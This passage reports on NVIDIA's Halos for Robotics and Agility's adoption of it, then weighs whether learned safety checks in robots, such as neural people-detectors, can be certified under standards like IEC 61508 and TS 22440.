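Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*, reports that the robot maker Agility is the first user of Halos. NVIDIA says Agility is building Halos into its system for detecting people. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory will help companies prepare for certification, but outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions will do the certifying. NVIDIA also says it leads work on IEC 61508 and TS 22440, and it has a commercial interest in how these standards treat AI.

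### Can a learned check be certified?

Those who think so can point out that industry already accepts evidence based on probabilities. Relays sometimes fail, and engineers certify them by their failure rate. A developer could limit a learned check to one narrow job, such as detecting people inside a marked area with fixed lighting, test it on a very large number of recorded scenes, and pair it with a different kind of sensor. The scope of TS 22440 assumes that AI can form part of a safety function. *CARe* shows that exact proofs about neural networks are possible when the problem is small and the equations are known.

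Sceptics reply that relays wear out in ways that engineers understand, whereas a network can fail on an ordinary object that was missing from its training data. Nobody can define "a person" or "a spill" exactly in terms of pixels, so there is no precise property to prove. Statistical evidence holds only while conditions stay the same, and homes change daily. Each time developers retrain the network, they have to collect much of the evidence again.

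The two sides differ mostly on whether a developer can describe and sample the conditions of use well enough. This may be possible in a factory cell, where the owner controls the lighting, the objects and who comes in. It is much harder in homes, where a check that has to recognise every kind of harm can't be tested against a fixed set of conditions. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on general household robots. Certifying a detector that only has to recognise people seems achievable, especially if a conventional sensor can stop the arm when the detector fails.
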